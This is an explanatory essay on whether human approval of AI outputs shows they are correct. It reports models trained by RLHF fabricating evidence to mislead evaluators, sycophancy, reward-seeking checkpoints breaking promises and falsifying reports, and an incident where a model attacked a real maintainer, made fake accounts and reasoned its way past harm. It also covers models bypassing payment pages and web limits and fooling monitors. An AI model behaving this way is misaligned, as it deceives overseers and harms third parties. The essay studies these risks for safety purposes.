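| Task and reward | Change in approval | False-approval rate | Evaluators' overall error rate |
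|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| QuALITY, general reward model | +9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| APPS, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three settings. With the task-specific reward model, evaluators were wrong more than half the time. Wen and colleagues calculated false-approval rates only from questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so the increase in false approvals doesn't come from the trained model failing on different questions.

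The evaluators kept up their effort, using their full three minutes on QuALITY answers before and after training and spending slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540). The trained QuALITY models made up more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read, and its wrong programs could pass every test an evaluator wrote, though it had not seen those tests in training. Models trained on actual correctness instead of approval became more accurate and misled evaluators far less often.

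Wen and colleagues presented this as an unintended result of ordinary RLHF, whereas earlier studies had set out to create misleading models. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) dispute this in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They had planned to build on the experiment, but noticed that their trained models gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time. Even before RLHF, the original model had chosen B in 88.5% of cases. This led them to inspect the code.

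The software cut each QuALITY story to about 482 tokens, roughly a tenth of the average length. GPT-4o rated the shortened text as insufficient to answer the question in about 86% to 88% of the examples. The reward models received only the question, the two possible answers and the argument from the model being trained, without any of the story. The model being trained usually couldn't work out the right answer, and the reward models couldn't recognise it, but they could still reward an argument for sounding plausible.

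The programming experiment had a milder version of the problem. The software cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the model's programs to 384 tokens. Chandna and colleagues suggest this limit may have encouraged dense code, which evaluators would find harder to read.

Chandna and colleagues then re-ran one of the three settings, QuALITY with the general reward model. With roughly the original set-up, the reward again rose while accuracy fell slightly. They then switched to a newer model, had it reason before answering, and gave both it and the reward model the full story. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as the reward increased. When they kept the newer model but cut the stories short again and hid them from the reward model, accuracy stayed close to chance.

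They describe this last run as free of *reward hacking* (getting a high score without doing the intended task) because accuracy did not fall as the reward rose. But Wen and colleagues' claim requires only that approval rises without a matching rise in correctness, and in this run the reward rose while accuracy stayed near chance. The run with the full story is stronger evidence against that claim, because it shows that the same kind of training can make a model more accurate when it has the information it needs.

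Chandna and colleagues had limited computing power and did not repeat the human study, the programming experiment or the setting in which false approvals rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. So nobody knows whether people would have found the better-informed model's remaining mistakes more convincing. If they did, and false approvals rose from 46.7% to 70.2% as in the original study, people would still approve fewer wrong answers, about 20 in every hundred answers instead of 24, because accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. Users would be better off, but approval would be a poorer test of whether an answer was right.

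The critics agree that, in theory, training on human feedback clearly gives models an incentive to mislead, and they say this has happened in commercial systems trained on users' feedback. But they doubt that Wen and colleagues' experiment shows how strong the effect is in standard training on paid raters' verdicts.

The original researchers reply that they withheld the story from the reward model on purpose, to represent people who don't have time to check a long text, and that earlier studies of debate also withheld it from judges. They defend cutting off long inputs as common in widely used training software, especially at companies with less computing power than the largest laboratories. They stand by their claim that the effect was unintended, but accept that people may disagree about what counts as unintended. Chandna and colleagues answer that judges in the earlier studies had other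 aids, and that the original paper mentions neither choice.

The defence works better for the reward model than for the model being trained. Hurried raters often judge arguments without checking the source, but few developers would deliberately train a model to answer questions about a text it can't read. The human results remain good evidence that optimisation can make wrong answers more convincing, even to people who played no part in training, but weak evidence about how often this happens when the model could have given the right answer. The programming result has held up better, since most problems were complete and the critics doubted that the cuts explained most of the effect. However, its reward was a rule based on two tests, and nobody has repeated that experiment without the cuts.

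### What users' clicks did to ChatGPT

The best-known commercial case involved thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model noticeably more *sycophantic*, meaning more inclined to tell users what they wanted to hear. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

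In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI partly blamed its model's sycophancy on a new reward signal based on users' clicks. The company thought this signal and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It said user feedback can favour agreeable answers and had probably amplified the problem.

Before OpenAI released the update, its standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the release process had no specific test for sycophancy, and OpenAI went ahead, which it later called the wrong decision. The user trial was a poor check on training that used clicks, because flattery could improve a model's results in both. The experts, who applied a different standard, did notice a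 change.

This case involved a real product, but OpenAI changed several things at once, so its account of how much the clicks contributed to the problem is a judgement rather than a measurement. It also didn't report how often users approved factually wrong answers. The problem may be worse with users than with paid raters, who have less reason to enjoy praise for a stranger's ideas.

### Learning what the grader rewards

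Besides particular habits such as fabricating quotations and flattering users, a model might learn a general strategy of working out what its scoring process rewards and then doing that. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this *reward-seeking* in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. In one hand-picked example, a user asked a model for a random odd number, but a stray block of data indicated that a grader would reward even ones. The model reasoned that it should give an even number, and did.

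A reward-seeking model and one that does what its developers intend behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. The truthful reporter and the human simulator in the vault example are hard to tell apart for the same reason. Højmark and colleagues therefore changed what models believed about the grader. They trained each model further on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, company memos and academic papers, written as if certain claims about the grader's preferences were true. They didn't just state those preferences in the prompt because a capable model might disbelieve them or suspect a test.

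For example, one copy of a model learned that graders reward single quotation marks in code while users prefer double ones, and another copy learned the reverse. The researchers then gave both copies ordinary programming tasks. Their measure was

$$\text{gap} = R(\text{grader wants single, users want double}) - R(\text{grader wants double, users want single})$$

where $R$ is how often a copy uses single quotation marks. If the first copy uses them 80% of the time and the second 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. A negative gap would mean that the model sided with users. The researchers needed the conflict because models tended to assume that everyone agreed. When an early test described only one party's preference, a model trained to please OpenAI's leaders adopted a style required by a fictional European law, reasoning that the leaders would want it to obey.

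To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained one version of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, to please graders, another to please users and a third to please OpenAI's leaders. The method mostly identified the right party, but on three of four sets of tasks it found that the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. It also detected a large change in a version of the same model that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat on tests. On one feature of coding style, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 to 86 points.

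The main experiment used four *checkpoints*, or saved versions, from different stages of a reinforcement-learning run for OpenAI's o3. The run was meant to improve the model's capabilities and included no safety training. Across 14 sets of programming tasks, later checkpoints followed the grader's preferences more often when these conflicted with the preferences of users or OpenAI's leaders, or with the fictional law. Their choices changed little in conflicts that did not involve the grader. The trend was clear on short programming problems but weaker and less certain on some longer tasks.

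The researchers also taught the earliest and latest checkpoints that graders and OpenAI's leaders disagreed about honesty. In the test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, though it needed the tool to finish its task.

| Checkpoint | Broke its promise, believing the grader rewarded finishing the task | Broke its promise, believing the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
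|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

At the late checkpoint, the copy that believed the grader rewarded honesty kept its promise 91% of the time, while the other copy did so only 13% of the time. An evaluator who tested only the first copy would have missed this difference. In a second test, where the model could finish its task only by falsifying a report, the difference between the copies was also much larger at the late checkpoint.

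These results concern unfinished versions of o3, not the model that OpenAI released, and the documents described an automated grader rather than human raters. A reward model trained on human verdicts is also a kind of grader, so a model could learn to track it in the same way, but the experiment doesn't show that one has. Højmark and colleagues considered other explanations, such as later checkpoints being better at absorbing the documents, and found that none accounted for the trend. The effect may not be general. In December 2026, vigji, a participant in the ARENA training course, reported in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* that the effect did not appear when the method was tried on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

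Training on a wider variety of tasks may make reward-seeking more common, even though a trick that works in one setting may fail in another. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) presents a mathematical framework for why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, with the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, including reward-seeking. An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, led to a similar hypothesis. In that model, enough variety in training can make reward-seeking dominant by the end, even if it is very rare at the start.

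A simple count helps explain the prediction. Suppose a developer runs 10,000 practice attempts. If all of them are in one environment, training can reinforce a trick that works only there up to 10,000 times. If they are spread evenly over 100 environments, training can reinforce that trick at most 100 times, but it may reinforce reward-seeking, or working out what the grader wants, in all 10,000. Doing the task as intended also works in every environment, so variety alone doesn't favour either. Reward-seeking is favoured when graders reward something other than the intended behaviour, which happens more often if the developer adds environments with careless grading.

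### Keeping some verdicts out of training

A developer who wants approval to remain useful as evidence should keep some cases, raters and criteria out of training. Each helps to detect a different problem:

| Kept out of training | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | Answers memorised or tuned to particular tasks | Persuasive mistakes of a general kind |
| Raters | Outputs fitted to the tastes of the original raters | Weaknesses that most people share |
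| Criteria | Side effects of the training target, such as flattery | Problems that nobody thought to test for |

New raters are not enough if they work in the same way as the old ones. In a study by Wen and colleagues, the people who judged QuALITY answers had not supplied the Chatbot Arena preferences used to train the general reward model, but training the system against that model still led them to approve more wrong answers. Some of the raters kept out of training should therefore have more time, better tools or more expertise than those whose verdicts train the system. They could, for example, check a quotation against its source or run a program on unusual inputs.

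The developer also has to avoid turning the reserved checks into a new target. Suppose a company trains 20 equally good versions of a chatbot and releases the one that its reserved raters score highest. If random error in each score has a standard deviation of about 2 points, the winner's score will on average be about 3.7 points too high. A fresh set of cases would give an unbiased estimate for the chosen version, provided the company used the set only once and did not then choose again.

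After every round of training, the developer should measure the false-approval rate again, using wrong outputs from the latest version of the system rather than an old collection of planted mistakes. In the example at the start of this section, three quarters of the original chatbot's mistakes were obvious. If the developer kept testing raters on the original chatbot's mistakes, the measured rate would stay at 32.5%, because the raters haven't changed. The developer would see the increase to 60% only by testing them on the new chatbot's mistakes.

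This takes a lot of work. To have a 90% chance of detecting a rise from 32.5% to 47%, the developer needs about 240 wrong outputs from each version, assuming independent verdicts. If 40% of outputs are wrong, finding that many requires somebody to establish whether about 600 outputs per version are actually correct. If only 1% are wrong, it requires checking about 24,000. Developers can check fewer outputs by searching where mistakes are likely, but those mistakes may be easier to spot than the rest.

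The coding agent's owner can apply the same rule on a smaller scale by setting aside some tasks that they never use to adjust the agent's instructions, and asking a colleague to check the results against what the software actually does. They should repeat the check when the company behind the agent releases a new version, even if its proposals look better. The company may have trained the new version on other users' approvals, which may also make its mistakes look better.

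## Inferring unsupervised behaviour from supervised approval

Suppose a colleague of the coding agent's owner checks a large sample of the agent's reviewed work against what the software did, and finds that 1% of the actions were wrong. This figure does not depend on the owner's verdicts, but it still describes work done under review, and the owner wants to know the error rate for next month, when the agent will run its commands without asking.

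### Where reviewed and later work overlap

If next month's work is a different mixture of the same kinds of task, the owner can recalculate. Let $P(x)$ be the share of reviewed actions that took place in situations of kind $x$, $Q(x)$ the share of later actions that will, and $e(x)$ the agent's error rate in such situations. Then

$$\text{later error rate} = \sum_x Q(x)\,e(x) = \sum_x P(x)\,\frac{Q(x)}{P(x)}\,e(x)$$

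Weighting each reviewed case by $Q(x)/P(x)$ makes it count for more if its kind is about to become more common. Suppose 90% of the reviewed actions were on small projects, with an error rate of 0.6%, and 10% were on large projects, with an error rate of 4.6%. If next month's work is split equally, each small-project case gets a weight of 0.56 and each large-project case a weight of 5, and the expected error rate rises from 1% to 2.6%. The new estimate is less precise because it depends mostly on the few large-project cases. With a thousand reviewed actions, it is about as precise as an estimate from 230 actions drawn from the new mixture.

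The calculation is valid only if two conditions hold. The reviewed work must include every kind of situation that the later work will, because where $P(x)$ is zero there are no reviewed cases to reweight. *Coverage* is the extent to which the reviewed work meets this condition. The agent must also make errors at the same rate in a given kind of situation whether or not anyone is reviewing.

Suppose that coverage is incomplete, and 5% of next month's actions will be in situations that nobody has reviewed, such as work on an unfamiliar database system. If the error rate on the other 95% stays at 1% and the unknown rate is $u$, then

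$$\text{total error rate} = 0.95 \times 1\% + 0.05 \times u$$

Since $u$ could be anything from 0 to 100%, the total could be anything from 0.95% to 5.95%. Reviewing more of the familiar work would make the 1% more precise, but the range would still be five percentage points wide. Reviewing a little unfamiliar work would narrow it much more. To conclude that the total is below 2%, the owner needs to know that $u$ is below about 21%. Thirteen independent actions on the new database, all reliably checked and all correct, would be enough to establish that with 95% confidence.

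The average error rate also doesn't measure how much the errors cost. Suppose one agent makes mistakes in 2% of its actions, and each costs $10 to fix. Another makes mistakes in 1% of its actions, and most of those also cost $10, but one in a hundred destroys data worth $100,000. Over 10,000 actions, the first agent's mistakes would cost about $2,000 and the second's about $101,000. An owner who reviewed 1,000 of the second agent's actions and noticed every mistake would still have about a 90% chance of seeing no data destroyed ($0.9999^{1000}$).

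### Unfamiliar situations and mistaken goals

An agent may do badly on new work because it lacks the skill. A coding agent that has only used one database system may write commands that another system rejects or interprets differently. Failures like this are often visible, and the owner can prepare for them by reviewing some of the new work first.

A system can also stay skilful in new situations while pursuing the wrong goal. Langosco and colleagues demonstrated this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) with agents trained on CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agents still cleared the obstacles and ran to the right-hand end, often passing the coin on the way.

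A person watching the training levels would have had no reason to object, because reaching the end and getting the coin always happened together. More levels of the same sort would not have revealed the problem either. But when the researchers moved the coin in a few per cent of training levels, the agents went for it much more reliably. The researchers knew which feature to vary, whereas the owner of a coding agent has to guess. For example, "fix the fault" and "make the tests pass" lead to the same actions on well-tested projects, so the owner would need to include some projects with poor tests to tell the two goals apart.

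The CoinRun agents were small networks trained from scratch on one game, so the experiment doesn't show how common the problem is in today's language models. Reward-seeking, in which a model works out what its grader rewards, is one way it could arise in them.

### When supervision is part of the situation

Even if the later tasks are identical to the reviewed ones, a system may behave differently when it has reason to think that nobody is watching. Its error rate then depends on both the task $x$ and whether the system takes itself to be observed:

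$$e(x,\ \text{observed}) \neq e(x,\ \text{unobserved})$$

If the agent asks for approval before every command, all the owner's cases are supervised and all next month's are unsupervised. The overlap is zero, so the same reasoning that gave a range of 0.95% to 5.95% gives a range of 0 to 100%. A million more supervised approvals would not narrow it. To reach any conclusion, the owner has to assume that the supervised and unsupervised error rates are similar, and needs a reason other than the approvals to believe it.

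For some systems, it is easy to infer unsupervised behaviour from supervised approval. A spam filter that receives only the text of an email can't respond to whether somebody will check its decision. A coding agent has more evidence of whether it is being supervised, since it can see requests for approval, read its own settings and notice when a project looks artificial. If training taught it to be careful in sessions with approval steps, it might be less careful in sessions without them, even if it has no plan to deceive anyone.

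Researchers who study unsupervised behaviour face the same difficulty, because a test is also a supervised context. How much a test reveals about unsupervised behaviour therefore depends largely on whether the model can recognise it as a test. Some of the most detailed evidence on this comes from an investigation into a test that went wrong. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) describes how the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. AISI says no real-world harm resulted.

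According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took actions outside the scope of the exercise in nine of 43 runs. UK AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, and the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic puts on its general-release models were off. AISI cautions that the public doesn't get models under this combination of conditions, so nine in 43 is not an estimate of how often the model would do this in ordinary use.

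AISI's researchers then tested eight models on 100 simulated exercises, with no connection to the real internet. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, report how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to somebody outside the exercise. They also read the models' written reasoning to see why they stopped short in the other runs:

| Model | Runs with an attempt | Main reason for stopping short in other runs |
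|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have the same clean record, but GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because it ran into obstacles or expected to, so it might have gone further if the attack had been easier.

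The Anthropic models released after Mythos 5 behaved much better, but they were also more likely to recognise the test, so Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell how much of the improvement came from better behaviour and how much from that recognition. Mythos 5 raised the possibility that it was in an *alignment* test (one of whether a model acts as intended) in only 2% of runs, while the later models did so much more often. When the researchers asked Mythos 5 afterwards what the exercise was for, 45% of its answers identified such a test. The question may have prompted the idea, but the gap suggests that a model's unprompted reasoning can understate what it can recognise.

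The attack rate measured in tests could be much lower than the rate in real work. Suppose a model recognises 90% of tests and never attacks in those, but attacks in 5% of the tests it doesn't recognise. Researchers would measure an attack rate of 0.5%. In real work that gave the model no sign of a test, the rate would be 5%.

Recognising a test can also make a model look worse than it is. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that the results of its commands were fabricated, and it may have attacked more readily because it thought the targets were imaginary. But a model can also mistake a real situation for a simulation. Mythos 5 described the real people it targeted in July as simulated, and Järviniemi and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that 0.76% of its internal traffic from real use contained signs that a model thought it was in a simulation. They therefore recommend treating bad behaviour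 in a test as important evidence even if the model said that nothing was real.

### Stated judgement and conduct

Many of the verdicts developers collect are about what a model says. A rater might ask the model whether some action would be acceptable and approve a sensible answer. Järviniemi and colleagues tested how closely such answers match what a model does during a task.

During long tasks, software periodically replaces the earlier part of a model's record with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious code in July and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise and that the internet was real. They either let the model continue, with another AI model simulating the results of its commands, or asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise.

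Given about four pieces of information, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would be out of scope and would harm a real person. When the researchers let it carry on instead, it continued the attack in every run, including all 25 runs with all 16 pieces. They counted either preparing or attempting an attack as continuing it. Adding a section that told the model not to attack had far more effect, but the model still continued in 3 of 25 runs.

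Six of the seven models in this comparison often continued an attack that they described as harmful when asked. A rater who saw only their answers would have been right to approve most of them, but would have learned almost nothing about what the models would do. The result depended partly on the question, since only Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 showed a clear gap between their answers and their behaviour when the researchers just asked whether the maintainer was real.

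One possible explanation is that models think about the harm when asked about it directly but focus on finishing during a long task. Depending on the model, 43% to 89% of the runs with attacks contained no explicit reasoning about harming real people or systems. But asking Mythos 5 during the task would not have been a reliable fix. When the researchers asked it about the maintainer after each step, it became more likely to say the maintainer was simulated as the work went on, although it had found no good evidence for this.

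The model's reasons were often poor. For example, it took a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although many human programmers keep such a file. Every clearly invalid argument the researchers found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have allowed the attack to continue. They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training rewarded finishing tasks, though they had no access to the training process. A reviewer who approves a model's reasoning may therefore be approving a justification for something the model should not do.

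All these experiments began from hacking exercises with safeguards switched off, so the gap may be smaller in other work. Less severe problems have also occurred outside hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, accessed data that required a token or a fee, and used link shorteners to get around limits on its web access. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic says the real-world impact was minimal and considers these cases much less serious than the hacking incidents it had reported earlier.

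The report collects cases and doesn't estimate how often they happen, but the cases include actions that a reviewer who sees only the finished work could easily miss. For example, a user who asks for a table of figures and gets the right ones can't tell from the table that the model bypassed a payment page to get them.

### Why users stop approving each action

Most people who give an agent more freedom do so without any formal test. As Claude Code users gain experience, for example, they go from letting the agent run without approvals in 20% of sessions to doing so in over 40%, and they also interrupt it more. Anthropic interprets the first trend as steadily growing trust and the second as continued monitoring. If that is right, the users' decisions are some evidence of the agent's competence, since they have seen much of its work.

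Usage data from Anthropic's own staff provide some support for this reading. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Greater independence coincided with better results, although Claude itself judged whether each session had succeeded.

Habit could produce a similar trend to trust. Anthropic reports that 62% of users have at some point turned off permission checks or told the software to stop asking about shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. Users may do this because the agent has earned their trust or because they find the prompts tiresome. The poor catch rate among Anthropic's 1,053 testers makes the second explanation hard to dismiss. Claude Code also required manual approval by default at the time of the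 autonomy study, so some of the rise must come from users eventually changing the default setting.

The increase in interruptions is better evidence that experienced users are paying attention, but it is also ambiguous. Users who have turned approvals off have to interrupt the agent to object to an action they could otherwise have refused. Anthropic also had Claude classify the reasons for 500,000 interruptions. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% of cases the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. An interruption shows that somebody was watching at that moment, but not that they would have noticed a dangerous command.

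Selection could also produce the trend without any user changing their mind. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 new users always let the agent run freely and the other 800 never do. If 120 of the first group and 180 of the second are still using it after 750 sessions, the share of users who let it run freely has doubled from 20% to 40%. Some of the 700 who stopped may have given up because the agent kept making mistakes on their work, and the experienced users' trust would not be evidence about those mistakes.

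Experienced users may also be better at directing the agent. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) studied about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, using Claude to rate each user's expertise in the task on a five-point scale. A novice's prompt typically led to about five actions by the agent, and an expert's to about 12. After adjustment for factors such as the kind of work, its value and the user's occupation, each step up the scale was associated with only 9% more actions, or about 41% more from novice to expert. Much of the original gap therefore came from other differences between the users and their tasks.

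With similar adjustments, about 15% of novices' sessions ended in success backed by firm evidence, such as passing tests, compared with 28% to 33% for users of intermediate skill or above. Anthropic could not see what happened to the work afterwards. An expert's good experience with the agent may justify that expert reviewing less, but a novice who copies the expert's settings would be relying on skill they don't have.

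People also tend to review less as the work gets harder. Anthropic studied actions taken through its programming interface, which other companies use to build their own agents. It found some human involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% of actions on highly complex ones. Approving each step becomes impractical when a task has hundreds of steps. But an agent's record on simple tasks is least informative about complex ones, so some users may be giving up review where they have the least evidence of the agent's competence.

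Even a user's well-founded trust can only reflect what the user has had a chance to see. If someone has completed 750 independent sessions without a disaster, and would have noticed one, the rule of three puts the disaster rate below about 0.4% per session, which still allows for three disasters in the next 750.

Removing manual approval may do little harm if something better replaces it. Anthropic examined Claude Code sessions that its safety system had flagged between May and June 2026. It found serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with its automated check. However, users chose their own mode, and the comparison excludes unflagged sessions. The result is consistent with manual approval adding little protection, but it doesn't show that the same users would have been safer with the automated check.

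### Evidence that reaches unsupervised work

The owner can learn about unreviewed work by letting the agent run and choosing afterwards which actions to check. The agent can't behave differently on the chosen actions, because nobody has chosen them when it acts. The owner can therefore reweight the results to estimate errors across all the actions, provided that every action has a known chance of selection. Suppose the agent takes 10,000 actions, 100 of them on the company's live systems. The owner checks all 100 and a random 300 of the other 9,900, and finds two errors among the 100 and three among the 300. Each of the 300 represents 33 actions, so the estimated total is 2 + 3 × 33, or 101 errors, about 1%.

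The checks should be unannounced. If the agent's instructions mention them, the result applies to work done when the agent knows it may be checked, and may no longer hold if the owner stops checking. Random checks are also a poor defence against rare disasters. Checking 3% of actions at random will miss a single catastrophic one 97% of the time, and will otherwise find it only after the damage is done.

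People discover some serious mistakes by noticing their effects. UK AISI says it discovered the July incident when its security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The owner of a coding agent could similarly watch for unexpected network connections, compare the database with a backup a week later, or count how many of the agent's changes other programmers had to undo.

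Developers can also search old records. After four incidents in which Claude reached the open internet during tests meant to be sealed off, Anthropic scanned past transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million the first scan picked out. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. Finding all four is encouraging, but a search that caught only half of such incidents would still do so about 6% of the time. A model's reasoning can also mislead automated reviewers. Järviniemi and colleagues cite Anthropic's conclusion that its monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5's behaviour in one of these incidents, because the model had justified its actions with invalid arguments.

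A more direct test is to give the agent the same tasks with and without signs that somebody is reviewing them. Similar error rates would support the assumption that observation makes no difference. But to have a 90% chance of detecting a rise in the error rate from 1% to 2%, the owner would need about 3,100 independent tasks in each condition and a reliable check of every result. The comparison would fail if the agent recognised both conditions as a test.

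Since no owner can rule out every problem in advance, it makes sense to remove review first where mistakes are cheap to reverse. Suppose random checks have shown that the agent gets at most 1% of some kind of action wrong. If a mistake costs $20 to undo, the expected cost is at most 20 cents per action, which is probably less than the cost of reviewing it. If a mistake could cost $100,000, the expected cost could be as high as $1,000 per action, and the owner should keep reviewing. Each time the owner removes review from more actions, they can check the results before going further.

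This could eliminate most of the work of approving actions. Claude estimated that only 0.8% of the actions in Anthropic's study of its programming interface were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, an owner would have to review about 80 actions in 10,000. Claude Code's automated check similarly aims to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's environment. If the agent can't make progress after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

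Good behaviour on reversible actions does not prove good behaviour on irreversible ones, which may involve different skills and different incentives to take shortcuts. The software also has to classify actions correctly as reversible or irreversible. It might classify posting a file online as reversible because the owner can delete it, even though somebody may already have copied it.

Another approach is to ask whether the system could do serious harm even if it tried. One argument in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is that the company's models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly. The report concludes that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. It acknowledges, among other limitations, that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes, and that some harmful behaviour may appear only in particular contexts and be harder to find than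 expected.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed this argument for METR. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They also came to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, based on examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version. The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but the reviewers say that Anthropic removed nothing and that they did not change their own conclusions.

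An argument from limited capability doesn't depend on how a model behaves when it thinks nobody is watching, but it stops holding as models improve. In AISI's simulated exercises, practical barriers were the main thing that stopped Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and Järviniemi and colleagues warn that more capable models may overcome such barriers. The owner of a coding agent can make a more durable argument of the same kind by limiting the agent's access. If the agent has no password for the live database and no way to get one, it can't delete the data, regardless of anyone's approval.
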